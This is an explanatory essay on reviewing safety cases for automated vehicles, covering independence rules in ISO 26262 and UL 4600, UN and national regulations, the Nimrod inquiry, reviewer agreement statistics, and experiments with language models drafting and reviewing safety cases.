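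A fixed value can be cautious for one hazard and optimistic for another. If engineers assume that the ADS has weak brakes, they overestimate the risk that it hits the car in front but underestimate the risk that the car behind hits it. The reviewer therefore has to check each value for every hazard in which it appears.

The choice of benchmark is only partly a technical question. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the creator of the safety case to define what "safe" means. Against the earlier illustrative rates, a system with an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour does better than the average driver (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) but worse than the more careful drivers (9.5 × 10⁻⁸). More testing cannot show which of these two rates is the right benchmark. Because the developer has an interest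 in the answer, a public authority should set the benchmark before the tests begin.

### The engineers who produce the evidence

One way to organise the work is to have four roles cooperate in an evidence workstream. The method developer addresses known weaknesses of the network with methods such as extra training on blurred images, and defines how to measure their effect. The data engineer manages the data set and checks how well it covers the ODD. The test engineer specifies the tests, including the data and metrics they need. The safety engineer makes sure the results are valid evidence for the safety case.

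These roles cover most of the judgements in the table. The data engineer can best judge which conditions are missing from the recordings, and the test engineer can say whether successive frames count as separate trials. The method developer knows how the network tends to fail, which helps with the misperception patterns. The safety engineer has to relate these judgements to the hazard list and the fixed values.

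In this scheme, the method developer also tests the measure. Someone who has spent months on a measure hopes for a good result and can influence it without cheating, for example by repeating a test after a disappointing outcome. If a test wrongly shows an improvement 5% of the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one false success 23% of the time. The team can prevent this by having the test engineer run the final test, or by recording every attempt.

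A more basic problem is that all four people work on the same project. They probably share a deadline and beliefs about the design, so someone outside the project also has to examine the case.

### Independence in the voluntary standards

ISO 26262 defines four levels of independence for its reviews and assessments. At level I0, the review is only recommended, and someone other than the author should do it. Level I1 requires that review. At I2, the reviewer must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must belong to a department or organisation independent of the authors' in management, resources and authority to release the product.

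The required level of independence depends on the integrity level (ASIL) of the product. The overall assessment of functional safety needs I3 for ASIL D and I2 for ASIL C, but only I0 for ASIL B. BMW's partly blocked lane is rated ASIL B. If that were the highest rating in a product, the standard would only recommend an assessment, and a close colleague of the people who wrote the case could carry it out. The review of the hazard analysis, however, always needs I3, because a mistake there can lower the rating and therefore the independence required for all later reviews.

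UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the developer if given enough independence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes UL 4600 as a voluntary industry standard that sets out claims for the manufacturer to support without prescribing the tests. The draft it reviews calls for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections to support the claim that perception works acceptably. An assessor could therefore accept the claim based on these two rates, although neither shows how the errors cluster.

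*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies a similar gap in audits against safety standards. An auditor can check every document the standard requires, but the argument that these documents show the product is safe remains implicit. A safety case makes that argument explicit, so an assessor can challenge it. This only helps if the assessor's task includes reviewing the argument as well as checking the list of documents.

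### Duties under the law

The UN rules of June 2026 apply to systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They divide the work among three parties.

The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling safety from development to use on the road. It must also write the safety case and show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor how the driving system performs. Connected Automated Driving adds that the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences.

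The January 2026 draft of the global regulation called for periodic independent audits of the safety management system, both internal and external, according to Sidley. Under the same draft, public authorities evaluate whether the tests and simulations are suitable, and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. An authority could therefore ask for the recordings of complete approaches that the PointPillars case lacks, though the draft does not require it to do so.

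The rules and standards differ in legal force:

| Rule or standard | Legal force in late 2026 | Who reviews before release |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | A colleague, another team or another organisation, depending on the ASIL |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An independent assessor, who may be an employee |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A condition for approval in countries that apply it, from the end of January 2027 if adopted | The approval authority or a technical service it appoints |
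| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | None until a country puts it into national law | Depends on the country |
| European Union | Binding | A national approval authority |
| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but the authorisation scheme needs further rules | The government |
| California | Binding | The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits |
| China | Mandatory national standard planned | Depends on the final standard |

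The EU's main text on approving fully automated vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from 24 March 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and makes an authorised company answerable for how the vehicles drive. In 2025 the government aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. California requires one permit for driverless testing and another for deployment, and in 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring applicants to submit a safety case.

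China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. More detail could make reviews more consistent, but it could also encourage manufacturers to consider only the listed provisions.

At the federal level in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to accept a safety case before sale. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), including any conflicts with existing American standards. Sidley points out that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. The draft clearly conflicts with this requirement because the quality of an argument is neither specific nor objective.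 In October 2026, NHTSA gave a UN working group a list of potential chapters that includes the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but the list does not impose any duty on manufacturers.

Regulation 185 would apply under the older of the two UN agreements, which makes the first review especially important. The Straits Times reports that a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covers authorities in the countries that receive the vehicles. Britain's representative replied that it covers only the authority that grants the approval. If that authority's statisticians overlook a false independence assumption, nobody in the receiving countries has to look for it. A manufacturer could also apply where it expects the least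 demanding review.

There are two partial safeguards. A country can notify the UN that it will not apply the regulation from the starting date, under the treaty terms reproduced in the United Nations notice. Guidance submitted to the UN vehicle forum for its November 2026 session is meant to help authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Consistent reviews would remove the incentive to look for a lenient authority, but all of them could still be shallow.

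### How companies approve a release

Where no authority has to accept the safety case, the developer's managers decide when the vehicle is ready. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company examines the results of all its safety methods in order and combines them with engineering judgement about the particular place and service. Waymo credits ISO 26262 with "significant insights" for its hazard analysis and calls UL 4600 a suggested standard, but neither description is a claim of full conformity.

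Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, announced in 2025 that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route in Texas before starting the service. This means the company itself judged that it had enough evidence for its claims. BMW's traffic-jam system, by contrast, needed approval from an authority as well as from the company.

An outside audit can add confidence only in what it covers. For example, confirming that a company has a procedure for reviewing hazards does not show that its hazard list is complete. Before relying on an audit, readers should find out whether the auditor saw the test data, could recalculate the results and had the power to delay the release. That power is the hardest of the three to secure when the company pays for the audit and schedules it.

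### Safety cases as paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

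The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and the safety case came to merely document that belief. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports, so the project had the independent review that the standards call for only on paper.

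Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who operate and maintain the system should help write the case, instead of leaving it to consultants.

Shorter safety cases would help reviewers of automated vehicles too. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air-traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. At three minutes a page and an hour a document, one reviewer would need more than ten weeks to read everything. Yu and colleagues write that reviewers with this much to read may resort to superficial checks of the presentation.

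The GSN standard uses a four-stage review process by Tim Kelly, who helped develop the notation. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check the diagram's syntax, then check whether the diagram expresses the argument fully, and finally try to defeat the argument. The last stage is the one that could expose a false independence assumption, but it is the easiest to cut short when time runs out. A team with limited time could instead start with the few claims that most affect the risk, and check the syntax with software.

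Reviewers cannot question an assumption that a short safety case leaves out. One solution is to write a brief main argument that gives the largest contributions to the risk and every assumption that, if wrong, could put the total over the target, and to provide the rest of the evidence on request.

Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a vehicle is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has therefore argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 has a similar purpose in requiring a search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. This search is likely to work best when the people searching have no stake in the release date and when managers treat finding a serious defeater as a success rather than a delay.

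The drafting of the UN guidance shows how easily a review can turn into a check for documents. Under an earlier text, companies were expected to have "effective communication channels" on safety, both internal and external. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would drop the word "effective", so the channels would only have to exist. Another change would replace the expectation that the company actively develops competence through structured training with a focus on whether training plans exist and are kept up. The proposal's stated aim is to streamline the text, and existence is easier to verify than effectiveness. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and checking that one existed would not have revealed the problem.

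### How far reviewers agree

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses how two safety experts rated 171 defeaters written by a language model. The defeaters came from an earlier study by Viger and colleagues and challenged two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. For each defeater, the experts separately rated the description of the flaw (what), the part of the case it affects (where) and the reason it matters (why). They scored each 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

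Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if each rater gave out the same scores at random. The results were:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it applies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In the cruise-control case, the experts gave the same score to the reasons for 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), slightly below the 57% expected by chance. Kappa can be low when nearly all scores fall in one category, and here both experts gave the top score to at least two-thirds of the reasons. The figures for "where" are more worrying because agreement was only moderate, although whether a challenge names the affected claim is almost a factual question.

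In the study, two raters scored how well the defeaters were written. It doesn't measure how often an expert would overlook a real flaw in a safety case. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in a case and count how many each reviewer finds.

Werling and colleagues thank 13 people for thorough reviews of their manuscript, yet it still contains the misprinted failure rates that make BMW's vote wrongly appear to meet its limit. Manuscript reviewers may read mainly for clarity, so the misprints don't show how carefully BMW reviewed the real system. But they do suggest that at least one reviewer of a safety case should recalculate every important figure from the raw counts.

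Adding reviewers, like adding sensors, helps less than it seems because they can all miss the same things. If each reviewer independently finds 60% of the flaws, two will find 84% and three will find 94%. But if a fifth of the flaws require knowledge that none of the reviewers has, and each reviewer independently finds 75% of the rest, each still finds 60% overall, while two find only 75% and three find 79%. Adding a statistician to a team of safety engineers may therefore help more than adding several more safety engineers.

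### Language models as drafters and checkers

Language models can draft parts of a safety case or look for its weaknesses. Rohlinger and colleagues summarise earlier experiments. In 2023, Sivakumar and colleagues had moderate success generating GSN safety cases with GPT-4, but the model's knowledge of the technical field was incomplete. In 2025, Odu and colleagues found such drafts "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify a critical system without human intervention.

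A checker can contribute defeaters such as one in the rating study, which challenges the cruise-control case for relying on a radar and machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody had analysed. Its reason was rated specific and reasonable, but the flaw it describes was rated generic, and it got no points for location because it identifies no particular claim. An engineer could raise the same objection to almost any learned component. To make it useful, someone would have to identify the claim that depends on the unanalysed behaviour and work out how that claim could be false.

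Rohlinger and colleagues also built a program to rate defeaters. It uses BERT, an older language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and classifiers trained on defeaters that the two experts had rated alike. The program reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it reproduced every rating. They also report that its ratings match those of the individual experts more consistently than the experts' ratings match each other.

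Agreement with an expert is a weak test of a program that rates defeaters. A program that gave every defeater in the cruise-control case the top score would be useless for finding bad ones, yet it would match the first expert on 55 of 75, or 73%. The second expert matched the first on only 56%. Training only on the ratings the experts agreed on also leaves out the defeaters they disagreed on, which are the ones where a reviewer most needs help. A trained program could still save time by filtering out incomplete or repeated defeaters before people read the rest.

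Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of whole safety and security cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four cases written by people and asked for a review under each of Kelly's four stages. They used three kinds of prompt, from a bare request to step-by-step instructions with a worked example, and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

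Each model rated the cases on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). The averages were all near the middle of the scale, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models' ratings differed on which case was better under which criterion. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. A developer who relied on one model's score could get a different verdict by switching models.

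The written comments were more useful than the scores. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a safety case for a drug-infusion pump claimed to prevent overdoses without giving any evidence, and it suggested pump tests and clinical data. Detailed prompts helped. On a scale where 1 is best, the informativeness of GPT-4o's comments on argument comprehension improved from 3.65 with the bare request to 1.5 with instructions and an example. All four models sometimes hallucinated. Some referred to nonexistent parts of the diagram, and some failed to list all the duplicate labels although the prompt asked for them. An ordinary program is better suited to that check because it can find every duplicate.

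In this experiment, people wrote the review criteria, converted several of the diagrams into text and graded the results. Two assessors agreed on grading rules using a sample, and one of them then graded all 960 reviews. The grades record how informative, coherent and useful the reviews seemed to that assessor. They do not measure what share of the flaws the models found, because there was no list of the flaws in the cases.

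The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the rate of invented details is probably out of date. The lack of an answer key would be a problem with any model. A better experiment would plant errors like those in the published calculations, such as a success rate in place of a failure rate, a per-hour limit compared with a per-frame result, or an independence assumption hidden in a context node. Researchers could then count the errors that people, models and teams of both find, and the false alarms that somebody has to check.
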